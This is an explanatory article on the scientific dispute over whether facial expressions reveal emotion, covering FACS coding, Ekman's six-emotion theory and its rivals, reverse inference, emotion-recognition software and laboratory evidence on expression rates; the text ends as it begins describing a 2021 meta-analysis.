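# Do Facial Expressions Reveal Emotion and Attention? The Evidence, the Six-Emotion Model and Face-Reading Software

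## The claim that a face shows what someone feels

Facial expressions are visible movements of the facial muscles, such as a smile, a scowl or a raised eyebrow. People have treated them as evidence of emotion since at least Aristotle, and Charles Darwin wrote a book on the subject in 1872. Psychologists have since tried to establish which movements go with which feelings, and companies now sell software that assigns an emotion label to a photograph or webcam video. How much a face reveals about a person's feelings or attention is disputed.

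One such program is FaceReader, made by the company Noldus. Noldus' blog post *Why so angry?* discusses someone whose expression is classified as angry while they look at a website, though few websites make people angry. The angry expression consists mainly of lowered brows and narrowed eyes, and Noldus points out that these movements also help a person focus on something close by. The program may therefore have detected the brows correctly and still given a misleading label to someone who was only reading. Noldus is less cautious in *FaceReader and the Facial Action Coding System (FACS)*, a help page updated in July 2026, where it calls facial expressions "the most effective way to convey information on one's emotional state".

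Mistakes of this kind matter more in some settings than on a website. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review by psychologists and computer scientists, lists settings where people already infer feelings from faces. American jurors and judges look for remorse in a defendant's face. The FBI and the US airport security agency have trained staff to spot emotions in faces, and therapists teach autistic people to match expressions to feelings.

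### From a feeling to a software label

Between what a person feels and a report that they are angry lie several steps, and each can go wrong separately.

1. **Inner state.** The person is angry, or is concentrating, or has a headache.
2. **Facial movement.** Muscles pull the brows down and together. The state may have caused this, but so may bright light, or a wish to look stern in front of colleagues.
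3. **Observer's label.** Somebody looks at a picture of the face and chooses a word for it, such as "angry".
4. **Training data.** A developer gathers a large number of pictures with labels of this sort.
5. **Classifier output.** A program trained on those pictures receives a new one and returns a label, usually with a score.
6. **Claim about the person.** An advertiser, teacher or employer reads the label and concludes that the person is angry.

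Face-reading software usually learns from pictures labeled by observers, without anyone asking the people pictured how they felt. Even if it reproduces the observers' labels perfectly, it will be wrong about a person's feelings whenever the observers were.

Some developers rely largely on a theory of which facial movements express which emotions, where others rely on observers' labels. Affectiva, whose software measures viewers' reactions to advertisements, explains its method in *AI-Driven Emotion Recognition 101*, a post on the blog of iMotions, a firm that sells research software. Its program first detects single movements, such as a brow furrow or a lip press. It then raises or lowers the likelihood of each emotion according to the movements present, using a mapping that builds on one by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen. If the theory is wrong, detecting the movements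 more accurately will not correct the output.

Customers who use face-reading software often make the final inference, from expression to feeling, themselves. Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, can return HAPPY, SAD, ANGRY, CONFUSED, DISGUSTED, SURPRISED, CALM, FEAR or UNKNOWN, with a confidence from 0 to 100. In *Emotion*, the documentation page for this feature, Amazon Web Services warns that the result "is not a determination of the person's internal emotional state", and gives the example of someone who puts on a sad face without being sad. A confidence of 95 for SAD therefore applies to the label for the picture. A customer who reads it as a 95% chance that the person is sad is making an inference that Amazon warns against.

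The name of a score can also lead people to infer a mental state from how a face moves. Affectiva's "engagement" score is a weighted sum of facial movements, including brow raises, smiles and lip presses, so someone who listens intently with a still face would score low.

### Recording the movement

The best understood step in the chain is recording what the facial muscles do. Humans have 17 groups of facial muscles on each side of the face, which move the features and fold the skin when they contract. The most sensitive way to measure this is electromyography, which uses electrodes on the face to detect the muscles' electrical activity, including contractions too slight to see. But people tolerate only a few electrodes at a time. Most of the 123 studies that Barrett and colleagues found measured between one and six muscles, and none of the studies took place outside the laboratory.

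Most researchers rely instead on what a trained person can see. Their standard tool is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978, drawing largely on work by the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. FACS is a numbered catalogue of visible movements called action units (AUs), each of which corresponds to the contraction of one muscle or a small group of muscles. AU4, the brow lowerer, comes mainly from the corrugator supercilii, a small muscle above the inner end of the eyebrow. AU12, the lip corner puller, comes from the zygomaticus major in the cheek and produces most of what people call a smile. AU6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes.

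Coders also grade how strong a movement is. The online guide *FACS Visual Reference* describes what they must see for each grade of AU4. Grade A requires a trace of the brows lowering or pulling together. Grade B requires the brows to come slightly down or slightly together or, if the coder sees no movement, a wrinkle or muscle bulge between them. If the wrinkle is permanent, it must deepen. The coder then records only "4B", because FACS has no code for anger or concentration. Ekman and Friesen put the emotional reading into a separate list, EMFACS, which matches combinations of action units to emotions.

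Learning the system takes about 100 hours, and coding a single minute of video can take two hours. Agreement between expert coders is fairly good, approaching .80 for individual action units on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sayette, Cohn and colleagues (2001) tested agreement on unposed faces in *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System*, filming people as they smelled odours, went through a stressful social task or encountered reminders of smoking. Two certified coders, working independently, had good to excellent agreement on which movements occurred, how strong they were and when they happened. This is solid evidence about step two of the chain but not about step one, because two coders can agree that the brows went down without knowing why.

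Automated coding tries to identify the same facial movements at scale. Programs are nearly always judged against human coders, who make some errors of their own, so a program's "accuracy" means how closely it matches them. By the late 2010s the best programs matched experts more than 90% of the time on well-lit, frontal, posed faces. Performance was lower on everyday pictures. In a 2017 competition using such pictures, 38 programs trained on a million images scored below 83% on accuracy and below .65 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged movements that were really there with the share of real movements that were flagged. F1 is more informative here because most action units are absent from most pictures, so a program that always answered "absent" would still have high accuracy. Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2015), in *Spontaneous facial expression in unscripted social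 interactions can be measured automatically*, tested a program on ordinary conversation and reported a mean frame-by-frame correlation of 0.61 with manual coding, which they judged good enough for observational research. These figures measure how well software detects movements, not how well it names emotions.

### The six configurations

A facial configuration is a set of facial movements, described without any claim about what they mean. Research on the face has concentrated on six emotion categories, which Ekman did most to popularise, and on one proposed configuration for each. The table gives the EMFACS codes that Barrett and colleagues list for these configurations.

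| Category | Action units | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | Brows down, upper lids raised, lower lids tense, lips tight |
| Disgust | 10 | Upper lip raised |
| Fear | 1, 2, 5; or 5, 20 | Whole brow and upper lids raised; or upper lids raised and lips stretched sideways |
| Happiness | 6, 12 | Cheeks raised, lip corners pulled up |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15 with 11 or 17 | Inner brows raised and drawn together, lip corners down, with a deeper fold beside the nose or a raised chin |
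| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | Whole brow and upper lids raised, jaw dropped |

Some of these expressions have everyday names, such as scowl (anger), smile (happiness), frown (sadness) and wide-eyed gasp (fear). "Frown" here refers to the mouth, though many British speakers use it for the brows.

The codes differ between authors. A recent version of the disgust face adds a wrinkled nose, narrowed eyes, parted lips and a visible tongue. In 1983, Ekman and two colleagues defined the sad face by the brows and upper lids, with no mouth movement. The happy and surprised faces vary less, and every list includes AU6 and AU12 for happiness.

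The configurations also overlap as defined. Lowered brows are part of anger, sadness and the fuller versions of fear. One version of the fear face, with AUs 1, 2 and 5, is the surprise face without the dropped jaw. When the psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues extended the list beyond the six, they gave confusion the codes 4 and 7 plus a tilt of the head. Both of those action units are in the anger configuration, and together they are nearly what FaceReader's website visitor was doing.

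### Reasoning back from the face

Concluding that someone is angry because they are scowling is a reverse inference, which means reasoning from an observed movement back to the state that supposedly caused it. The inference depends on P(anger | scowl), the probability that a person is angry given that they are scowling. Experiments usually measure P(scowl | anger) instead, by trying to make people angry and counting how often they scowl.

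The two can be far apart. Nearly everyone who has just been swimming has wet hair, but on a rainy day wet hair is poor evidence of a swim. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / P(scowl)

P(anger) is how common anger is in the setting, and P(scowl) is how common scowling is there for any reason. Among people reading websites, anger is rare, but scowling may be common because people lower their brows to read. If so, the probability that someone who scowls is angry would be low even if every angry person scowled.

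The probability that a scowling person is angry, P(anger | scowl), is easy to confuse with the probability that an angry person is scowling, P(scowl | anger). Barrett and colleagues explain the difference carefully, but in one of their own diagrams they define "positive predictive value" as the second probability, when it is the first.

### Four tests

Barrett and colleagues want a facial configuration to pass four tests before anyone treats it as the expression of an emotion. Until it does, they would describe a scowl only as a scowl, not as an expression of anger.

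**Reliability** is how often the expected facial configuration appears when the state is present. If people scowl most of the time when they are angry, the scowl is reliable for anger. This rate needs to be compared with how often a person scowls at other times, because a man who scowls all day will also scowl whenever he is angry.

**Specificity** is how rarely the configuration appears when the state is absent. If people also scowl when they are confused, sad or suffering from indigestion, scowling has low specificity for anger, no matter how often angry people scowl. In Bayes' rule, these extra scowls raise P(scowl), which lowers P(anger | scowl).

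The review grades both qualities with the same cutoffs:

| Rate | Support for the claim |
|---|---|
| 70–90% | Strong |
| 40–69% | Moderate |
| 20–39% | Weak |
| Below 20% | None |

Barrett and colleagues adapted these bands from Haidt and Keltner's *Culture and Facial Expression* (1999), in which 40 people in the United States and 40 in India said what they saw in 14 expressions. The top band goes back to Ekman and the bottom one to James Russell, a leading critic of his, and the moderate band covers the range between them. The bands are conventions from research on how observers name faces, and Barrett and colleagues presume that they also suit studies of how often people make the faces. Readers can move the line if they think 70% is too strict, or too lenient for a courtroom, but some line is necessary, because the usual alternative is to ask only whether a result beats chance. That can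 be a very low bar. An observer who guesses among 51 options will be right about 2% of the time, so a rate of 20% is ten times better than chance but still means that observers are wrong four times out of five.

**Generalisability** is whether a finding holds across situations, people and cultures. A laboratory finding that American students scowl at an irritating film clip generalises only if people react similarly to irritation in traffic and at work, and if infants, people blind from birth and people in small, remote communities do too.

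**Validity** is whether a measure captures the state it claims to capture. Even if people who receive an electric shock always made the same wide-eyed face, a researcher who called it the face of fear would still have to show that they were afraid rather than irritated or startled. Researchers can ask them, but some people do not notice their feelings or cannot put them into words. Heart rate, sweating and brain scans depend less on anyone's opinion, but the review found no bodily or neural pattern that reliably identifies any one emotion category. Researchers can therefore check the face only against the participant's word, an observer's impression or their own assumption about what a shock does to people, all of which are also judgements.

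## The six-emotion theory and its rivals

The six pairings of facial expression and emotion come from basic emotion theory, the view that certain emotions evolved as distinct kinds, each with a characteristic expression. Paul Ekman gave the theory its best-known form in the 1970s. Its defenders have since changed it a good deal, and several other schools of psychologists reject it.

### From Darwin to Ekman

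Painters matched faces to emotions well before psychologists did. In 1668 Charles LeBrun, court painter to Louis XIV, told the French academy of painting which facial expression matched each of Descartes's six passions: wonder, love, hatred, desire, joy and sadness.

In *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), Darwin paired particular movements with particular states of mind and concluded that the chief expressions are the same throughout the world. But he chose the pairings himself and did not measure how often people in a given state make the face he assigned to it. He covered well over six states, including determination, modesty and meditation.

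Darwin treated most expressions as leftovers of acts that had once been useful. On his account, a sneer is what remains of an ancestor's bite, and anything other people learn from it is a side effect. He wanted to refute the anatomist Charles Bell, who had argued that humans have certain muscles only for expression and that this was evidence of God's design. Crivelli and Fridlund point out in *Inside-Out* (2019), a critical history of the theory, that later theorists have credited Darwin with nearly the opposite view, that expressions evolved to show emotion.

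In 1924 the social psychologist Floyd Allport accepted that facial expressions are leftovers of once-useful movements, but argued that children learn which feelings go with them. In 1962 the American psychologist Silvan Tomkins argued instead that the brain has inborn "affect programs," each of which produces a particular facial expression when triggered. He eventually named nine affects, relying on his own observations, especially of his young child.

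Carroll Izard and Ekman, both influenced by Tomkins, looked for evidence across cultures, and Ekman's research included remote communities in Papua New Guinea. Ekman settled on six emotions. Izard's longer list included interest, but Ekman doubted that the interest face differed from the look of someone simply paying attention.

### What Ekman claimed in 1992

*An Argument for Basic Emotions* (Ekman, 1992) set out the mature theory, which Ekman described as more of a research agenda. He used "basic" in two senses. The first is that emotions such as fear and anger are separate states, not just points on a scale from pleasant to unpleasant. The second is that evolution shaped them to deal with "fundamental life-tasks" such as facing danger or losing someone. Ekman noted that a person could accept the first without the second.

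Ekman listed nine characteristics of basic emotions. Each emotion has a distinctive universal signal, usually a facial expression, and other primates show something comparable. Each has its own pattern of bodily changes and its own kind of trigger. For instance, losing someone important causes sadness in many cultures, though who counts as important varies. Responses such as facial expression and heart rate should go together to some degree. Emotions also start fast, usually last seconds, follow an automatic judgement of the situation and arise without being chosen. He did not treat any of these characteristics as essential.

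He considered the evidence for a universal facial expression strong for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust. It was weaker for surprise, because people in one of the two preliterate cultures studied did not distinguish surprised faces from fearful ones.

Ekman called each emotion a family with many possible expressions, and he and Friesen had described more than 60 for anger. All of them share the brows, upper lids and lips of the EMFACS anger face, but its tense lower lids are optional, as are several other movements. Ekman called the shared part the theme and suggested that it comes largely from evolution, while learning and circumstances produce the variations. He expected to find the theme in every instance of the emotion, and he did not think the boundaries between families were fuzzy.

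Even so, he accepted that a basic emotion can occur with no visible sign. The person may be suppressing the expression, out of habit or on purpose, or the emotion may be too weak to move the face. How strong an emotion must be to show may differ between people.

Ekman also acknowledged that amusement, relief, pride and contentment all share one smile, so the face alone does not distinguish them. He repeated a rule from his earlier work that an observer can most safely infer an emotion from quick, organised changes in a combination of face, body, voice or physiology, a standard that software analysing a photograph cannot meet.

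### Display rules

Display rules are learned norms about which expressions people may show, to whom and when. Many people know to smile at a party and look solemn at a funeral, whatever they feel. Ekman and Friesen added the idea to their theory in 1969 to explain why the expected expression is often missing or different. In their account, an emotion triggers an inborn program that sends its pattern to the face, and the person then suppresses, weakens or covers the pattern to obey the rule. Because this control is imperfect, traces of the original expression may "leak" through.

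The best-known evidence comes from a 1972 study in which Ekman and Friesen showed American and Japanese participants a disgusting film. The two groups made similar facial movements when they watched in private, but their faces differed in a social situation. Ekman concluded that the private expressions were universal and biological, and that cultural rules had changed the public ones.

### The theory today

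Dacher Keltner, Daniel Cordaro, Jessica Tracy, Disa Sauter and Alan Cowen are among the theory's leading defenders today. They have extended it from still pictures of faces to the voice, gaze, posture and touch, and to how these change over time. In *Emotional Expression* (2019), Keltner, Sauter and colleagues reviewed dozens of studies and counted more than 20 emotions that people signal in these ways. People show embarrassment, for example, with a controlled smile, a lowered head and averted eyes, and pride with a smile, a tilted-back head and an expanded posture. Some of these emotions have no facial expression of their own. People can convey gratitude by a brief touch, but researchers have not found a distinct face or vocal sound for it.

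The defenders have also weakened their claims about the original six. In *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), the philosopher Andrea Scarantino questioned Keltner and Cordaro alongside two critics, Alan Fridlund and James Russell. Keltner and Cordaro maintained that the six emotions have distinct facial movements, but they rejected the idea that every instance of an emotion produces the same signal. They accepted that the movements vary with the person and the context, that the expected patterns are less frequent than earlier researchers assumed, and that the link with felt emotion is weak. Correlations between the predicted movements and what people say they feel are usually between .25 and .40, so one accounts for roughly 6% to 16% of the variation in the other. Keltner and Cordaro pointed out that laboratories seldom provoke real terror or rage.

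They even wanted to drop the word "basic", because they could not say what a non-basic emotion would be. The word is still used. In *The expression of awe*, Keltner and Monroy (2026) call awe a basic emotion whose expression has "some degree of universality".

In an abstract on the website of the AI company Hume AI, Keltner, Cowen and Jeffrey Brooks write that emotions often blend and that no sharp boundaries separate them, "contrary to basic emotion theory". Keltner and Cowen now disagree with Ekman's 1992 position that the boundaries between emotions are not fuzzy, but they still hold that categories such as anger are fundamental to how people feel emotions and recognise them in others.

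### The version that software adopted

A simpler theory circulates outside emotion research, in which each of six or seven emotions has one facial expression that is the same in everybody. Ekman's company, the Paul Ekman Group, says on its website that there are seven universal emotions, each with distinctive signals. The computing paper *A multi-label text sentiment analysis model based on sentiment correlation modeling* describes six emotions as universal "across cultures and species", although Ekman called the evidence from other primates old and unsystematic. Even the review *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* summarises the theory as a kind of "one-to-one" correspondence between emotions and patterns of behaviour.

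The simple version is convenient for developers because it turns the theory into a list of labels, but it leaves out the families, the thresholds, the other channels and the display rules. The display rules may be the most serious omission. If Ekman was right about them, a program would need to know which rules a person is following before it could interpret their smile, and a photograph does not contain that information.

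In *The Universality of Emotion* (2025), the literary scholar Bradley Irish cites a survey in which 88% of emotion researchers agreed that there is compelling evidence for universals in "any aspect of emotion". This does not show that they support the six-emotion theory. Someone could agree because people everywhere grieve, and still reject the claim that six emotions have universal facial expressions.

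The essay *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that each side has spent much of its effort refuting a position the other mostly does not hold. Ekman attacks the idea that expressions are pure convention, and Barrett attacks the idea that each emotion has a perfect match in behaviour. The true correlation between expressions and emotions lies between zero and one, so both can claim to be right. This is a fair description of how the argument has often gone, but anyone who wants to infer anger from a scowl needs to know how strong the correlation is.

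### Four rival accounts

Fridlund once worked with both Ekman and Izard but broke with them around 1990. He proposed the behavioural ecology view, in which facial displays signal social intentions to others rather than reveal feelings. In *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, Fridlund (2015) calls them social tools. A smile invites friendship or play, a sad face asks for help, and a scowl warns someone to back off. A person can want any of these things in any mood, so a car salesman's smile may help him sell cars whether or not he is happy.

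If Fridlund is right, changing the audience should change the face even when the feeling stays the same. In his experiments, how much people smiled varied with their company, including when they were alone but believed a friend was taking part elsewhere. He also cites a 1999 study by Michelle Yik in which participants matched the standard faces to messages such as "back off or I'll attack" as often as to emotion words.

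One objection is that revealing one's intentions seems unwise. Fridlund replied in *Debate* that the signal is conditional. A threatening face means that an attack may follow if the other person does not change course, and both sides may prefer a warning to a fight.

Russell begins with core affect, which combines valence (how pleasant a state is) with arousal (how activated it is). Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activated, so core affect alone does not separate them. Russell treats what people call fear as a loose collection of components. Someone who meets a bear may judge it dangerous, feel afraid, have a racing heart and look around for a way out. Any of these might move the face, and Russell guesses that the eyes widen because the person is looking around. If so, people who search without fear should also make the "fear face", while frightened people with nothing to search for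 should not.

An experiment by José-Miguel Fernández-Dols and colleagues fits the second half of that prediction. They showed people a clip from a horror film, and participants who reported fear but did not look for an escape route rarely made the expected face. The experiment is not decisive, because a film may frighten people too mildly to cross Ekman's threshold.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, first author of the 2019 review, developed the theory of constructed emotion. She argues that the brain makes each instance of emotion from context, past experience and learned concepts, as part of its main job of regulating the body. Anger covers many situations, from seething through a meeting to shouting at a driver, and these call for different actions, so Barrett expects the face to vary from one instance of anger to the next. She objects even to Ekman's families because they still assume one best instance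 around which the others vary, as she explains in her notes on *Prototype views of emotion concepts* on the How Emotions Are Made website.

Barrett's theory of constructed emotion predicts that facial expressions will vary, but almost any messy result would fit that prediction. A harder test is whether the situation and a person's concepts predict which expression appears. The evidence here has gaps. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, knew of no study that had tested the theory with infants, though it makes detailed claims about how children acquire emotion concepts. They also describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Hearing the names did not help people learn the categories, although Barrett gives words a central role.

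Appraisal theorists hold that emotions come from how a person evaluates what is happening, such as whether an event is new or whether something stands in the way of a goal. Several of them, including Klaus Scherer, argue that particular evaluations cause particular facial movements. A full "anger face" would then be several separate movements that happen to occur together. Ekman objected to Andrew Ortony and Terence Turner's version of this proposal because he saw no evidence that the single movements they described have universal meanings. He also noted that the disgust face can consist of just one movement. Some appraisal theorists, such as Richard Lazarus, nevertheless accept a set of universal emotions.

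Lowered brows, the movement that appeared on the website reader's face, show how the accounts differ:

| Account | When the brows should go down | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic emotion theory, as Ekman stated it | In anger, unless the person hides it or feels it only weakly | Strong, unhidden anger without lowered brows |
| Behavioural ecology view | When someone wants to warn another person off, angry or not | Scowls that do not change with the audience or with what the person wants from it |
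| Russell's components | When something the person is doing requires it, such as peering | The feeling of anger still predicts the scowl once other components are held constant |
| Theory of constructed emotion | In some instances of anger, depending on the situation and the person's concepts | The same movement in nearly all instances, across people and cultures |
| Appraisal theories | When the person makes a certain judgement, perhaps that something is in the way | The same judgement regularly leaves the brows still |

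Only Ekman's account makes anger itself the main explanation for a scowl, and it does not rule out other causes.

### Do display rules make the theory untestable?

Russell accepts that display rules exist, but in *Debate* he objects to how Ekman used them. In the Japanese-American study, nobody had said in advance which rule the Japanese viewers would follow or what face it would produce. Researchers inferred that a rule was operating only because the predicted face did not appear, and that no rule operated in private only because it did. With this reasoning, either result is consistent with the theory.

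After Fridlund found that an imagined audience affects solitary smiles, Ekman made the problem worse in 1997 by allowing that some people may follow display rules even when they are alone. Fridlund points out that the Japanese-American study assumed the opposite, that people don't follow these rules in private. Ekman did not explain how to tell when someone alone is following a display rule.

Keltner and Cordaro defended the theory by citing thousands of studies that it had inspired, including work on emotions that early researchers ignored. Keltner, Tracy and colleagues (2019), replying to Crivelli and Fridlund, complained of an "outdated treatment", a narrow focus on six faces and too much reliance on single "critical tests" of a theory with many parts. They are right that the theory has changed. But a theory can inspire many studies and still be hard to test, and neither defence includes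 a way to detect a display rule other than noticing that the expected face is missing.

Ekman gave a better defence in his 1992 article. He predicted that someone who holds back an expression will still have distinctive activity in the brain areas that send information to the facial nerve, which would be evidence of suppression that doesn't depend on the face. Researchers could also ask people beforehand what they would let others see in different settings, and then test them in those settings. Display rules therefore need not make basic emotion theory untestable, but we can learn little from a missing expression unless someone has specified the rule first.

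Fridlund has a similar problem. Ekman accused him of explaining away every solitary expression by supposing the person had imagined an audience. Fridlund's experiments largely avoid this problem because he arranged the imagined audience in advance. His suggestion that a man who scowls at himself is his own audience is harder to test.

If the revised theory requires only a weak relation between feelings and faces, critics may also wonder what result would count against it. Scarantino suggested to Russell that happiness might cause smiling in the way smoking causes cancer, by making it more likely. Russell replied that smoking researchers went on to isolate particular chemicals, and that emotion researchers would likewise have to find out what about happiness produces a smile, and when. Defenders of the theory could answer him by predicting how strong the relation should be in a particular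 setting.

### A rejected reconciliation

Van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile Ekman's tradition with Barrett's. They sorted the research using four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about behaviour: how it works, how it develops, what it is good for and how it evolved. Both camps largely agreed that emotions help an animal respond well to its situation. Van Heijst's team then distinguished emotion, a bodily response that promotes survival, from feeling, the mental representation of that response. They proposed that basic emotion theory explains emotion and Barrett's theory explains feeling.

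Their review of animal evidence only partly supports the six faces. Fearful expressions overlap considerably in humans and great apes, and human smiles and laughter have likely counterparts in apes. They reported no evidence so far of clear facial expressions for anger, surprise or sadness in great apes, but cautioned that such expressions may exist.

Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, rejected the proposal. They wrote that dividing emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory, and called the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable" because they rest on different assumptions and need different methods of evaluation. Barrett and Theriault (2025), in *What's Real?*, illustrate the difference with scowling. If a new experiment contradicts earlier findings about scowls and anger, researchers who see anger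 as a natural type with strongly similar instances may suspect that the experiment was flawed, while those who see it as a varied population may conclude that its expression depends on context.

Barrett's side has the stronger argument about faces in this exchange. Van Heijst and colleagues place facial expressions on the emotion side of their division, but Barrett disputes that an angry person's body produces a characteristic face, and describing hers as a theory of feeling does not settle that dispute. Her claim that the theories need different methods is less persuasive here, because both sides make predictions about what people's faces do. If the two camps can agree on when someone is angry, they can film that person and count the scowls. A high rate of scowling across many situations and cultures would be a serious problem for Barrett, and a low rate among people with no reason to hide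 their anger would be a serious problem for Ekman.

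## How often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion

Testing how often angry people scowl could settle the argument between Ekman and Barrett. Counting scowls is easier than identifying who is angry, because no instrument detects anger. Researchers need a record of what the person felt, called ground truth, to compare with the face. They can get it from the event that provoked the feeling, the person's own report, observers or bodily measurements, but each source has its own weaknesses.

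### Deciding what someone feels

The simplest way to identify a feeling is to infer it from the event. A researcher brings out a snake and assumes fear, or removes a prize and assumes anger. In 1983 the psychologist Joseph Campos and two colleagues gave babies a cookie, then took it away and left it in sight but out of reach. The babies appeared to scowl when they lost the cookie but not while it was in their mouths, and the researchers interpreted the scowl as anger. Barrett and colleagues object that the babies may have been confused or generally upset, since the researchers relied only on common sense to identify the feeling as anger. Campos's team later concluded that lowered brows and pressed lips go with distress in general.

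To find out what participants felt, most researchers ask them, usually by having them rate how strongly they felt each of several emotions. Some people have trouble noticing or naming their feelings. Timing is also a problem, because a researcher cannot match a single rating for a whole film to the two seconds in which the face moved.

Observers can also judge what someone feels, but if they can see the face, their judgement depends partly on the expression being tested. An observer who believes that scowls mean anger will call a scowling person angry, and the study will then show that angry people scowl. Judgements based on other clues may give a different result. In 2007 Linda Camras and colleagues tested 11-month-old babies in the United States, China and Japan, using a growling toy gorilla head to frighten them and holding their arms to make them angry. Observers judged from body movements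 that the babies were fearful or angry, but the babies' faces moved in the same way in both situations.

Emotions are no easier to tell apart from bodily measures. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, combined 202 laboratory studies with 8,443 participants to test whether each emotion has its own pattern of heart rate, blood pressure, sweating, breathing and similar measures. Provoking an emotion changed the body, and 59.4% of the measures rose on average, but the changes did not clearly separate one emotion from another. Results also varied between studies of the same emotion. For 54% of the averages, at least 30% of the variation came from differences between studies rather than chance in sampling. It made little difference whether the experimenters used films or asked people to imagine a scene.

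The team also trained a program to name the emotion from the pattern of bodily changes. It identified anger fairly often, but it also labelled other emotions as anger at nearly the same rate. One reason for caution is that Barrett is a senior author of this analysis and the result supports her theory. A bigger one is that most of the studies recorded only a few measures. More than half of the values the program needed were missing, and the researchers had to estimate them, so richer recordings might still reveal a pattern. Robert Levenson, a psychologist who worked with Ekman on this question, has argued that laboratory provocations may be too weak to produce a distinct bodily pattern for each emotion.

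Even if anger had a distinct bodily pattern, researchers would still need another way to establish when people are angry. To identify the pattern in the first place, they have to judge who is angry from the event or from what people report. Research on faces has the same problem. To test whether a scowl reveals anger, a researcher must first infer the anger from something else, and that inference needs the same kind of proof as the one about the scowl. Barrett and colleagues conclude that these experiments measure agreement between a face and somebody's judgement, although researchers often call this agreement accuracy.

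Sometimes researchers infer the emotion from the face alone, which makes the reasoning circular. A 2014 ultrasound study recorded fetuses knitting their brows at 20 weeks, and the researchers described this as an expression of distress. The mothers were resting and the scan did not disturb the fetuses, so the knitted brows were the only evidence of distress.

### Inside a laboratory study

Experiments on this question go back to Carney Landis's in 1924, and most follow the same steps. Researchers provoke an emotion, check that it occurred (usually by asking), record the face and calculate how closely the emotion and the expression correspond.

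The measured rate can depend on which facial movements researchers count. In a 1997 experiment by Fernández-Dols and colleagues, 22 of the participants watching a horror film reported disgust as their main emotion at a particular scene. Of these 22, 8 (36%) wrinkled their noses and none raised the upper lip. In the 2002 edition of FACS, Ekman and his co-authors treat both the wrinkled nose (AU9) and the raised upper lip (AU10) as central to the disgust face. The same recordings would therefore give a rate of zero if both movements were required and 36% if either was enough.

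Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), in *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*, reviewed experiments of this kind and compared three ways of calculating how closely emotion and expression match. The simplest is the share of participants who make the expected face. Another is a correlation across people, which measures whether those who report more of an emotion also move their faces more. Individual differences can distort this correlation, because some people have livelier faces and some give higher ratings for the same feeling.

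The third measure is the correlation between feeling and facial expression within each person. Each participant sees many pictures or hears many jokes, and the researcher checks whether their expression changes as their feelings get stronger or weaker. Reisenzein and colleagues consider this measure the most informative because it compares people only with themselves.

In 1994 Ekman and Erika Rosenberg had people rate their emotions at several moments in two disgusting film clips, and compared each rating with the face at that moment. The expected expression accompanied the emotion about half the time, which is one of the better results for Ekman's theory. But the figure pools several emotions and expressions, and Reisenzein's team thinks the rate for disgust alone was almost certainly lower.

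### Results for each emotion

The table summarises the 2013 review's results. The last column is the average correlation within a person, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Emotion | How many people showed the face | Correlation within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | Smile: 57% after a joke, 90% after an unexpected funny event | .56 to .73 |
| Other positive emotions | No figures | .04 to .36 |
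| Surprise | All three parts: 0% to 8%; single parts: usually a minority | .46 |
| Disgust | Wrinkled nose or raised lip: up to 37% in most studies | .04 to .35 |
| Sadness | No figures | .10 to .40, but .74 in one study |
| Anger | 4% of children whom another player had cheated | .19 |
| Fear | Whole face: none; at least one part: 18% during a frightening film | .06 to .11 |

People make the expected face more often when they are amused than when they feel other emotions. In one experiment, every participant gave a full smile, with raised cheeks, when the experimenter clowned around. In other studies, people usually smiled without the raised cheeks that complete the happy face.

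Surprise, by contrast, often doesn't produce the expected face. In one study, participants walked out of the laboratory into a strange room that had not been there before. Between 21% and 33% of them showed any given part of the surprise face, depending on the part and the version of the experiment. It is hard to attribute these low rates to the event not being surprising enough.

The figure of .74 for sadness is somewhat uncertain. Observers rated the participants' faces, and a lowered head may have influenced their ratings. The film also showed a woman crying, and some participants may have been copying her.

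The low numbers for anger and fear are much less certain than those for surprise, which many experiments have tested. The 4% comes from a study in which second-graders lost a game and a prize to a child whom the researchers had told to cheat. The children's reports of anger were almost unrelated to the anger observers saw in their faces (a correlation of .06). The within-person figures for anger and fear come from a single 1980 experiment in which people only imagined upsetting scenes.

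### Weak emotions and hidden faces

Reisenzein and colleagues looked for signs of Ekman's two explanations for a missing expression, weak emotion and suppression.

Weak emotions seem to be only part of the reason people don't make the expected face. Stronger feelings brought a closer match between feeling and face for amusement, but not in direct tests of surprise and sadness. Facial electromyography can detect expressions too faint to see, but its correlations with feeling were usually lower than those from visible movement. When spider phobics approached a spider, 33% of the highly distressed group showed at least one part of the fear face, compared with 6% of the mildly distressed group. The expression was more common with stronger fear, but two thirds of the highly distressed group still showed no part of it.

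If people were hiding their expressions from others, their faces should match their feelings better when they are alone. Except for amusement, the match was usually poor even then. Company had no effect on expressions of surprise, and people smiled and laughed more at funny things when a friend was present. For disgust and sadness, company sometimes increased expression and sometimes reduced it. Hiding therefore probably explains some missing expressions but not most of them.

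Reisenzein's team suggested that Ekman's theory might still hold if an emotion produces its expected face only when the person is not controlling their expression and some further "factor X" is present. For surprise, they and others had tested several candidates for factor X, including whether the event is novel, complex, long-lasting or relevant to the person's goals, but none turned out to be it. The team also concluded that none of the rival theories could explain the whole pattern.

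### The averages, and a dispute over them

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) ran three meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) to estimate how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion. An earlier version by the same pair covered 47 studies and 3,599 people.

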